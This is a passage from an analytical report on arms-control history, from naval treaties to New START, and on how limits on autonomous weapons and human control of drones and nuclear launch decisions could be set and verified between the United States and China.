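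The rule broke down again almost as soon as the Second World War began. On 3 September 1939 a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia*, killing more than a hundred people. The submarine's captain had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Germany dropped its restrictions on submarine attacks over the following months. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, without waiting to see whether Japanese submarines would keep the rule.

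A rule that drones must wait for a distant operator's approval could fail in the same way. A drone might have to circle within range of enemy guns or transmit signals that reveal its position, and the enemy could make compliance harder by jamming the link. The submarine rule suggests that armed forces will abandon such a requirement if they keep losing weapons because of it. This is another reason to let drones finish attacks on targets already chosen.

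Restraint on bombing cities had a different weakness, in that it seems to have depended on the target's ability to retaliate. In September 1939 Britain and Germany both accepted an appeal from President Franklin Roosevelt not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw that month and Rotterdam the following May, and neither Poland nor the Netherlands could bomb German cities in return. Over the same period Hitler held back from bombing British cities, which Lamberth and Scharre attribute to fear of retaliation.

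German aircraft bombed London by accident on the night of 24 August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and Germany began its sustained bombing of London on 7 September. The error may only have hastened the end of restraint on bombing cities, since Germany was already losing patience with its attacks on British airfields. But neither side could reliably prove that an attack was accidental, and bombers often missed their targets by miles. In May, German aircraft had bombed the German city of Freiburg by mistake, and Germany had blamed the Allies.

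In 1940, both sides wanted to limit their bombing, at least for a while, but could not control their forces well enough to do so. Autonomous weapons may navigate much better than bombers did then, but they could still attack the wrong target and leave a rival unsure whether the attack was deliberate.

### Interceptors and multiple warheads

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that had opposite results, one limiting missile defences and the other limiting offensive missiles.

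The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two sites with 100 interceptors each, and the two governments later cut this to one site. Both feared that a good defence would tempt its owner to strike first, since it could shoot down the few missiles the other side had left to retaliate with. Giving up interceptors was also a fairly small sacrifice, because the interceptors of the time did not work very well. The United States closed its only site in 1976, months after it became operational.

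The two sides relied on satellites to check compliance. Large radars were essential to missile defence and took years to build. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar. The delay in detection did little harm because the radar could not yet operate when the Americans found it.

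One clause of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty came close to limiting a mode of operation. It barred each side from testing ordinary air-defence missiles "in an ABM mode", meaning against ballistic missiles. An air-defence missile might have some ability to intercept a warhead, but its owner could not rely on it without tests, which the other side had a chance of seeing. A ban on testing autonomous target selection could work in a similar way if the other side could see the tests.

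The ABM Treaty lasted until June 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against countries outside the treaty, such as North Korea. Interceptors also looked more useful by then. The Soviet Union had warned that an American exit would justify leaving the START treaty on nuclear forces, but Russia stayed in START and negotiated another agreement (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*).

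The SALT I Interim Agreement, the second agreement of 1972, is the closest parallel to a treaty that limits the number of drones but not their software. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union, but it did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had already begun to deploy missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, and the Soviet Union began to do the same in about 1975.

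To see why this mattered, suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy each silo.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Enemy missiles destroyed | Missiles the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 |

An attacker with single-warhead missiles uses up its whole force and leaves half the enemy's missiles intact, but with ten warheads on each missile, it can destroy every enemy silo and keep most of its own missiles. Real attacks would go less smoothly, and submarines could still retaliate. Even so, multiple warheads made striking first more attractive without any increase in the number of missiles.

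In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying multiple-warhead missiles, with inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow was almost certain to reject. The Soviet Union did not want to be stuck behind, and proposed a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing, which would have let it catch up with the American technology. The United States did not want to give up its lead. Henry Kissinger, who oversaw the American negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what multiple warheads would lead to.

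The best chance to stop missiles with multiple warheads probably came before the SALT talks opened in November 1969. Each side could observe the other's flight tests from a distance, so a ban on testing would have been fairly easy to check before either side had a working system. The United States started its tests in August 1968. Once engineers had proved the design, a missile with ten warheads could look much like a missile with one, so the SALT II treaty of 1979 needed special counting rules. START II, signed in 1993, would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles, but it never took effect, and Russia abandoned it the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

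Weapons such as the Harpy have chosen their own targets for decades, so autonomy is already further along than multiple warheads were when the SALT talks opened, and it is too late to prevent the first tests. A ban on large swarms that coordinate their attacks might still come early enough, if neither side has tested them enough to rely on them.

### Medium-range missiles and New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further than SALT I. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. American missiles in West Germany could have reached Soviet targets in roughly ten minutes, so removing them gave Soviet leaders more time to check a warning. A limit on autonomy would have a similar purpose.

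The ban covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, because nobody could easily tell from outside which warhead a missile carried. Both sides gave up more weapons than they were worried about, which made the limit clearer and compliance easier to check. The banned SS-20 still looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors measured neutrons to tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe this test in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and argue that AI has no equivalent.

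The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, reportedly in trials dating back to 2008. American officials later said that Russia had fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for some purposes, and over short distances from a mobile one. Each test could look legal on its own, they said, but together the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied any violation. The United States left in August 2019, partly because the treaty did not restrict China, which had built many such missiles.

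A state could use the same trick with autonomy. It could test target-selection software on an unarmed surveillance drone and test the weapon under human control, then combine the two. A rule that applied only to complete autonomous weapons might not cover either test.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, is the most recent case. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. During some of these, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, a rule that was easy to apply but inaccurate, since a bomber could carry 16 to 20.

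New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but said it would respect the limits, and it apparently did so, at least roughly. Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes an American assessment "with high confidence" that Russia had carried out no "large-scale activity above the Treaty limits". The limits outlasted the inspections, though the United States still had satellites and years of earlier data to rely on.

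In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States did not accept, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would observe the limits as long as it saw the United States doing so (Isachenkov 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). A senior American official then denied there was any "gentlemen's agreement" (RFE/RL, *New START*).

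The two countries have kept to expired limits before. When SALT I ran out in October 1977, each said it would keep observing the freeze, and they stayed roughly within the SALT limits until 1986, even though the United States never ratified SALT II. But those limits mostly applied to launchers, which satellites could count. New START limited the warheads inside the missiles. The Insider, an investigative news site, reports that Russia's Yars missile can carry up to six warheads but typically carried three or four under the treaty. Russia could add more without building new missiles, and the United States has similar spare capacity.

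In July, Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026) reported that a Russian ambassador had accused Washington of preparing to use this capacity, but had conceded that Washington had announced no increase in warheads. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described a complete lack of dialogue, with Washington holding out for a better agreement that would include China. On 19 November, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised talks on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that their statement contained no steps towards limits.

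Both sides may still be exercising restraint, but each is finding it harder to tell whether the other is. The ability to quickly add three warheads to a missile is much like the ability to switch a drone to autonomous mode, except that loading warheads takes longer and involves people and equipment that a satellite might see.

### A ban on lasers that blind

In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had fielded them widely, although a Chinese company was already marketing one. The United States and China joined the ban, and it has held so far.

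Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the success of the ban on blinding lasers, but armies gave up very little by accepting it. Blinding lasers had little military value, and the ban still allows lasers for aiming and measuring distance. It also allows lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily, which CNAS says can achieve a similar effect in battle. Many people also found a weapon that blinds for life especially cruel.

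The drafters defined the forbidden laser by its purpose instead of its power, so the ban did not require guesses about future technology. Such a definition works when few states want to cheat. If a limit on autonomy also depended on purpose, as the American definition does, a government that badly wanted autonomous drones could evade it by not mentioning their autonomous mode.

### Did the agreements change anything?

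These cases are not a random sample, because states choose which agreements to sign. They may sign mainly those that require only what they would have done anyway. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in 1996 to explain high rates of compliance with treaties in general. If they are right, good compliance shows little about whether a more demanding limit would hold.

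Morrow's data allow a comparison between states that had ratified the relevant treaty and states that had not. On the four subjects where individuals had least scope to break the rules, both enemies complied fully in 57 percent of cases if both had ratified, and in 37 percent if neither had. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, also found that ratification by both sides strengthened reciprocity. States that ratify may differ in other ways from those that do not, so the gap of 20 percentage points is not necessarily all due to the treaty.

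Some agreements also required their members to give up valuable weapons. The signatories of the Washington treaty broke up valuable ships, and the parties to the INF Treaty destroyed missiles that their armies had only recently deployed. This is good evidence that rivals can keep such an agreement for years after signing it. It is weak evidence about whether the United States and China will sign one, because the sample leaves out the many limits that rivals never agreed on.

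Sceptics such as the strategist Colin Gray have argued that arms control works only where it isn't needed. They reason that enemies who need an agreement distrust each other too much to make one, while friendly states can agree but have no reason to fear each other. The ABM Treaty and the ban on blinding lasers both partly fit this view. In the treaty's case, the defence that both sides gave up barely worked.

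Rivals have sometimes limited weapons that were militarily useful, as with the INF Treaty and the restraint on poison gas. As CNAS points out, even the threat of gas forces enemy troops into masks that make it hard to see, breathe and shoot. Germany used gas to murder millions of people in the Second World War, but fear of retaliation in kind kept it from using gas on the battlefield, even in a war for survival.

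The sceptics have a stronger case about rules for fighting. The submarine rule and the restraint on bombing cities collapsed when each side most needed the other to keep them. These failures matter less for a limit meant to prevent an accidental war, because it does not have to last once a war has begun.

### How a limit on autonomy compares

The table uses the framework to rate each case and two possible limits on autonomy. The ratings are judgments. "Military value" means the value of what states gave up or would have given up.

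| Limit | Military value | Clear line? | Could forces comply? | Could rivals check? | States needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 | High | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Five | Held for about 14 years |
| Submarine rule, 1930 | High | Yes | Only at great risk | Often | All naval powers | Collapsed in war |
| Bombing cities, 1939 | Uncertain | Partly | Not reliably | Yes, but not intent | Two | Collapsed within a year |
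| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Low at first | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Two | Lasted 30 years |
| Multiple warheads, 1970 | High | Yes | Yes | Mainly before testing was complete | Two | No agreement |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Medium | Yes | Yes | Well until 2001 | Two, then also China | Lasted about 31 years, with a late breach |
| New START, 2010 | Medium | Yes | Yes | Well until 2020 | Two | Lasted 15 years |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Yes, by purpose | Yes | Poorly | Many | Still holds |
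| A person chooses every target | High | Only with detailed rules | Poorly under jamming | Poorly | Two at first | None yet |
| A person decides on the first shot in peacetime | Low to medium | Fairly | Usually | The shot, but not who decided | Two | None yet |

A requirement that a person choose every target has almost none of the features that helped past limits hold. It would restrict something as militarily valuable as multiple warheads, expose the weapon to some of the risk that the submarine rule created for submarines, and be harder to check than either of those limits. Having only two parties would help at first, as it did with the nuclear treaties, but drones are cheap and many other countries can build them. There is no historical evidence that such a broad limit would survive a major war.

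A rule that a person must order the first shot has much better prospects. In peacetime, both navies would lose little by keeping an officer in charge of weapons that could start a war, if their ships could still defend themselves against incoming missiles. The main danger is that a mistake would be taken for a deliberate attack, which is how restraint over London ended in 1940. If an uncrewed boat fired by mistake, the other side would see the shot at once but could not quickly find out whether an officer had ordered it.

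## How could each side check the other's autonomy?

If two navies agree that only a person may order the first shot, each needs a way to find out whether a person ordered a shot fired by the other's uncrewed boat. The evidence is in the boat's software and in the other navy's control room.

Inspecting the boat in advance would be of limited use. Suppose Chinese inspectors visit an American base on Monday and are satisfied that every boat waits for an operator's approval before attacking. On Tuesday the Americans can install software that doesn't wait, and the boats will look the same. For this reason, Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considered it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself.

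Some weapons would not need an update to become fully autonomous. A semi-autonomous drone may already find, track and rank targets, then wait for a "go" signal. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) pointed out that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch.

Developing an autonomous mode that commanders trust takes much longer than switching it on. Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive trials in that mode, which a state would struggle to hide. Their argument is still persuasive for a swarm of two hundred boats, but less so for a small drone, which engineers can test in a simulator or a warehouse.

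### What else inspectors would learn

More frequent and intrusive inspections would make cheating harder, but the host may have good reasons to refuse them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model one state that can arm in secret and another that monitors it and can respond with war or its own build-up. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

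If the small discount between one period and the next is left out, cheating is unattractive when:

> [λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates, all of which the two sides could use to reward compliance. G is how much better off a cheater would be with the new weapons than after being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

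With invented values of S = 10, G = 50 and k = 0.5, a state with a 5 percent chance of success per period must face at least a 16 percent chance of detection. If the chance of success rises to 15 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 65 percent. Weapons that a state can acquire quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

The model also assumes periods short enough for the monitoring state to react before its rival has armed much. That is reasonable for warships, missile silos, and the development of an autonomous mode, which may take months or years, but not for switching on a finished mode, which may take a night. A ban on testing therefore gives inspectors a better chance of catching a violation in time than a ban on use alone.

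Closer monitoring also makes the host more vulnerable. Inspectors looking for an autonomous mode could learn where the drones are stored, which radio frequencies they use and what their cameras fail to recognise. Their government could use this to bomb the stores, jam the links or camouflage its tanks. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the host can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would be better off with one. But Coe and Vaynman found that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

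Their historical evidence includes Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. They found the same conflict between openness and security among the great powers in the interwar period and the Cold War. Together these rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The cases are good evidence that the problem is common, but governments do not always object to inspections for the reasons they give. Altmann noted that some have used supposed problems with verification as a pretext for rejecting arms control.

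A state also gives up more by being open if its government controls the press and its military owns the sites to be inspected. China would therefore probably give up more than the United States under equal inspection rights, because foreigners can already learn more about American forces from public sources.

### Why drones are a hard case

Some technologies make this conflict worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the differences with two variables. One is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The other is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

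| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects | Warships: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies and called the bottom right corner the "dead zone". They illustrated it with the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it wasn't one. Inspections might have helped, but American officials feared exposing other military and commercial secrets.

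The dead zone also includes motor vehicles, but states have had little reason to ban them, so the lack of agreements on them is weak evidence that verification was the obstacle. The anti-satellite talks are better evidence, because both sides seriously discussed a limit.

Inspectors can tell an armed drone from a civilian one by its bomb rack, but the rack doesn't show whether the drone waits for a human decision. Vaynman and Volpe's comparison between military and civilian uses therefore does not fully capture the problem of checking autonomy.

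### Inspecting code, airframes and chips

Inspectors could read a drone's code or run the drone in a test chamber with its radio link switched off. These would be the most direct checks, but reading the code would also show a rival how to fool the drone. Much of a modern system's behavior depends on a neural network, a program made up largely of numbers learned from examples. As Fujimoto and Benz point out, methods for interpreting such networks do not yet produce conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. Testing the drone in a chamber avoids the need to interpret its code but covers only the situations inspectors think to try, and neither method prevents a later software update.

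A less intrusive check would compare the software on each drone with a version that both sides had approved. Inspectors could do this without reading the code by comparing hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from files. Changing any part of a file would almost certainly change its hash. A match would show that the drone had the approved software on the day of the visit, but the inspectors would still need to know what that version does. Armed forces also need to update software frequently to fix faults and counter new forms of jamming, so they would resist waiting for a rival to approve each update.

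Another approach is to limit visible features instead of software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest size, weight and payload as examples. A complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest version to check, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and attachment points for weapons. But around 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, according to Altmann, and few would give them up.

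A limit on range could still reduce the damage that hidden autonomy could do, though it would not show whether a drone was autonomous. Two fleets that stay a hundred kilometres apart cannot attack each other by mistake with drones that fly only ten kilometres. But the limit would also ban long-range drones under full human control, and a state could evade it by launching short-range drones from a larger drone.

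States could also build a limit into hardware. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with coded locks that prevent an unauthorised crew from detonating them. A drone's fuse could require a fresh code from the operator's console before each attack. Inspectors could check the circuit and seal it, and replacing a sealed circuit in ten thousand drones would be slower and more visible than sending a software update. However, the lock would only prove that a code had arrived, and a computer at headquarters could have sent it. Jamming could also block a code sent by a person.

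Limiting the power of a drone's processor would probably ban too much, though it seems simpler. A drone needs image processing to follow a tank a pilot has picked, and much the same processing lets it find another tank. The chips are cheap and have many civilian uses. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone used a commercial Nvidia module of a kind sold for robots.

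### Rules about behaviour

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to limit behaviour when a technology is in the dead zone. They caution that the other side may detect a violation only after the damage is done. That is true of a rule against autonomous attacks, but violations of some other rules would give a warning.

For example, two navies could agree that armed uncrewed boats must stay at least 20 kilometres from the other side's warships in peacetime. Radar could often detect a violation before anyone fired, and neither navy would need to know whether a person or a program was steering the boat. A boat travelling at 70 kilometres an hour would take about 17 minutes to cover the distance, which gives officers on both sides time to call each other.

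A rule about distance works less well in a narrow strait, where ships may not have room to stay 20 kilometres apart. Small boats are also hard to pick out among waves and fishing vessels. The rule is a good way to prevent accidents, but it does little to prevent breakout, because a state could comply for years while keeping an autonomous mode ready for war.

### Proving afterwards that a person decided

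Since nobody can confirm in advance that a drone will wait for approval, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks after they happen. Their scheme has five steps:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands and a video of the operator's hands. The weapon makes its own record of the shot.
2. A computer produces a hash of each record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from its hash.
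3. A sealed device on the console stores the hash and the time of the order. It sends both to a similar device on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fired. Gubrud and Altmann call these "glass boxes", because both sides would know their design.
4. Inspectors regularly collect the hashes, while the state that made the attack keeps the full records.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the inspectors ask for its record and compute the hash again. If it matches the one they already hold, nobody has altered the record since.

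The order must come before the shot, and the copy on the weapon shows that its link to the console was working. A drone that explodes on impact cannot return its glass box, so Altmann proposed that it send its data to the console just before the attack. Jamming could block that transmission. The console would then still show which target the operator had approved, but not whether the drone hit it.

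The inspectors could pick attacks at random or investigate those that looked suspicious. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person and for swarms that split into more independent groups than their operators could control. States would hand over the records once the information in them no longer affected the fighting, typically after some months and at most about a year. In a war, that is a long time for a violation to go undetected. If a weapon fired in peacetime, a government could release the record the same day to show that its officers had not ordered an attack.

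This is probably the most promising of the methods because it reveals so little. It reveals slightly more than Gubrud and Altmann claimed, since the number and timing of the hashes would show how often and when a force attacked. But a rival would learn nothing from them about the drone's code or its blind spots.

A state could still cheat. Its army could have someone press a button whenever the software chose a target, and every record would be genuine. The records would at least show how long that person had looked, so inspectors would notice if approvals routinely took two seconds. A state could also hide a fleet of drones without glass boxes. If one of those drones attacked, the missing hash would be evidence of a violation, but only if the victim could prove whose drone it was.

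An unused autonomous mode would leave no record, so a state could pass every check until a war began. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and test the equipment. The scheme is much better suited to checking a rule about who orders the first shot than a ban on having an autonomous capability.

### How negotiators counted hidden warheads

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1970s with the warheads hidden inside missiles. In the SALT II treaty, they agreed to treat a successful test as evidence about every missile of the same type.

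SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), counted a missile as having multiple warheads if either side had flight-tested that type with two or more independently aimed warheads, even if the type had also flown with only one. It applied a similar rule to types of launcher. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where the Soviet Union had similar-looking silos for single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles, the treaty counted every silo as holding a missile with multiple warheads.

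The type rule deliberately overcounted. If a state had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if it carried only one. But neither side had to look inside a missile, and each had a reason to keep its types clearly separate.

For aircraft, SALT II relied on "functionally related observable differences", visible features that showed whether an aircraft could perform a particular mission. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers that shared their basic design with a heavy bomber. To keep them out of the bomber count, it had to give them visible features showing that they could not perform a bomber's mission.

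Existing heavy bombers without long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from those with them, and the difference did not have to serve a function. The United States fitted its B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles with distinctive curved fairings where the wings met the fuselage, so that Soviet satellites could identify them.

Under SALT II, if a state had tested or deployed an uncrewed aircraft to deliver weapons, every aircraft of that type counted as a weapon carrier. Unarmed types fell outside the treaty's definition of a cruise missile only if they looked different from cruise missiles on the outside.

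An equivalent difference is hard to find for autonomy. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates and has no camera, radar or other seeker cannot pick out a tank. Once it has a camera, no visible feature shows that a person must choose the target. A state could mark its human-controlled drones with a special fin, but the fin would be no more reliable than a written declaration.

START, the nuclear arms treaty signed in 1991, went further by requiring the two sides to share data from missile tests. During a test flight, a missile broadcasts measurements of its performance, known as telemetry. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an American explanation of the treaty, the testing side had to hand over recordings within 50 days, along with the information needed to interpret them. It also had to provide the missile's acceleration over time and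 the moments when it released its warheads. The other side could use this data to estimate how much weight the missile carried and count the releases.

SALT II allowed encryption of telemetry unless it impeded verification, which left room for argument. START restricted encryption to retired missile types, a few test flights and data that mattered less for counting warheads. The receiving side could compare the tapes with broadcasts it had picked up itself, so forging them would have been difficult. New START later relaxed these rules. Under the *New START Annex on Telemetry*, each side could encrypt the data from any launch if it did not plan to share that data.

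START also covered missiles that a state had tested with only a few warheads but built to carry more. For some new types, the treaty text posted by Equipo Nizkor set a minimum warhead count based on weight. The minimum was 40 percent of the weight the missile could carry, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type and rounded down. A missile able to carry 3,000 kilograms, with a lightest warhead of 250 kilograms, would count as having at least four warheads even if it had flown with two.

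An equivalent rule for autonomy would count a drone as autonomous if its sensors and processor could support autonomy. That would guard against a sudden software update, but it would also count nearly every modern drone with a camera. Sharing test data is more promising for large swarms. States could announce major exercises and exchange logs showing when operators approved each attack. The other side could compare the logs with the radio signals it had picked up, although it couldn't tell from a signal whether a person or a computer had sent it. Small drones would be much harder to cover, because armies fly them far more often than they test long-range missiles.

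### A drone attacks after losing its link

Suppose an American ship is watching a Chinese naval exercise. A Chinese drone circles over several old boats used as targets, and jammers cut its radio link as part of the exercise. Forty seconds later the drone dives and hits one of the boats. China has 5,000 drones of this type.

Under a type rule modelled on SALT II, one demonstrated autonomous attack would make all 5,000 drones count as autonomous. The rule is harsh, but it makes more sense for software than it did for warheads, because China might be able to copy the tested software to every drone overnight.

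However, the Americans know only that a drone hit a boat and that they detected no radio link to the drone. Autonomy is one of several possible reasons for this, so they can't yet conclude that the attack was autonomous.

| Explanation | Did the drone choose the target? | Evidence against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picked the boat before the jamming, and the drone homed in on it | No | The boat came into view only after the link failed |
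| A cable, relay aircraft or satellite kept the operator connected | No | A search finds no cable or other signal |
| The drone was flying to fixed coordinates | No | It turned to follow a moving boat |
| The drone fell out of control and hit the boat by chance | No | The same thing happens several times |
| The drone's software picked the boat | Yes | An operator's earlier record shows approval of that boat |

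Seeing a drone hit something after losing its link adds little evidence that it can choose targets. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Americans start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that this type can. They expect a drone that can choose targets to hit something after losing its link 90 percent of the time, and one that can only home in on a target already chosen for it to do so 60 percent of the time. The attack then raises their estimate from 20 percent to only 27 percent.

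Now suppose the boat had sailed out from behind an island after the jamming began. If a drone that chooses targets would attack it in 50 percent of trials, and one that doesn't would attack it in 2 percent, the suspicion that the drone chooses targets rises to 86 percent. A type rule should therefore apply only when a drone attacks something that no operator could have seen while the link was working. Negotiators could also include attacks long after the link failed, such as those after the five-minute limit in the second draft clause, even if an operator had picked the target.

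China should have a chance to answer before all 5,000 drones count against a limit. START's procedure for defective tapes could serve as a model. The side that received them had 45 days to complain, and the other side then had 30 days to explain or replace them. Here, China could produce a sealed record of the operator choosing the boat. If it had no record or refused to share one, the Americans would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* calls that decision essentially political, because monitoring almost never removes all uncertainty.

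A narrow rule would be easy to avoid in peacetime. China could have an operator select every target before the jamming began, and use a closed building to test whether the drone could choose targets itself. The rule would mostly catch autonomous targeting in large exercises, careless tests and another country's war.

### Nuclear inspections and AI chips

Nuclear agreements show that rivals can build good verification systems, although it usually takes them more than one attempt. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Soviet and American-Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest system in each group had no known major failures and caught the few known serious violations. This record would not include violations that nobody discovered.

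Earlier nuclear inspections did worse, repeatedly missing secret sites because inspectors concentrated on declared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments responded by giving inspectors more power. Baker concludes that states should start with a limited system that they can expand quickly, and develop ways to check equipment without exposing secrets. That advice also suits drones. Two navies could begin with glass boxes on a few dozen uncrewed boats and extend them to other weapons if the equipment worked.

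Baker's technical proposal transfers less well. It deals with training AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which would carry mechanisms to help inspectors check what they had done. Most later proposals have a similar focus. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker and several colleagues wrote in 2025, describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, drafted an agreement that would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips. Fujimoto and Benz, writing in 2026 about military AI specifically, still saw verification as a research problem and called on AI researchers to help lead the work.

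Large training runs are comparatively easy to find because they need so much equipment, but training a drone's recognition model can take far less. Suppose the model needs 250 billion calculations to process one image, and engineers train it on 100,000 images, 500 times each. Training takes about three times as many calculations per image as running the model, so the total is roughly 4 × 10¹⁹. One high-end chip doing 400 trillion calculations a second could finish in about 26 hours. A large run using 10,000 such chips for 100 days would do nearly a million times as many calculations. A limit on training calculations low enough to catch the drone model would also cover a huge amount of ordinary civilian work.

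Even a perfect record of how a drone's model was trained would not show whether the drone was autonomous. An army can train a model to recognise tanks and highlight them for a pilot, which a limit on autonomy would allow. A few lines of code can then connect the same model to the weapon's trigger, with no further training.

Methods designed for data centres could be more useful for targeting software at headquarters, if that software depends on large models running on many specialised chips. They might show which model a military data centre was running and how heavily. Inspectors would still need records from officers' screens to find out whether anyone had rejected a target.

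## What have the United States and China agreed about human control?

The leaders of the United States and China have published one commitment on human control, which concerns nuclear weapons. An American official has described a wider commitment, but only in an interview. The two countries have not agreed to inspections, sealed records or shared test data for military AI.

### The nuclear commitment of 2024

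In August 2022 China cut off most senior military contacts with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025) recounts some of the close encounters that followed. In May 2023 the US military accused China of flying a fighter in front of an American surveillance aircraft and, days later, of sailing a destroyer across the path of an American destroyer. China blamed the United States for sending vessels so close to its shores.

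President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California on 15 November 2023. They agreed to restore military contacts and to begin government talks on the risks of AI. They did not pledge to ban the use of AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, or in the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported days earlier that they would.

The talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that officials discussed the technology's risks and its global governance. They issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

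Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. This time, according to the White House, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). They also promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but those terms are so vague that they rule out very little.

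The nuclear promise required little change from either side. Biden had forbidden the use of AI to get around American launch procedures a month earlier, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, said neither country had been about to give AI such control. Still, China had resisted a public declaration for months, so getting one was a diplomatic achievement.

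The promise covers only the final decision. Software could report incoming missiles and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide could accept it. A human would have controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, as promised, but the software may have determined the result. In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian argues that AI's influence is much harder to manage because AI enters nuclear systems at many points, rather than simply replacing the person who makes the final decision.

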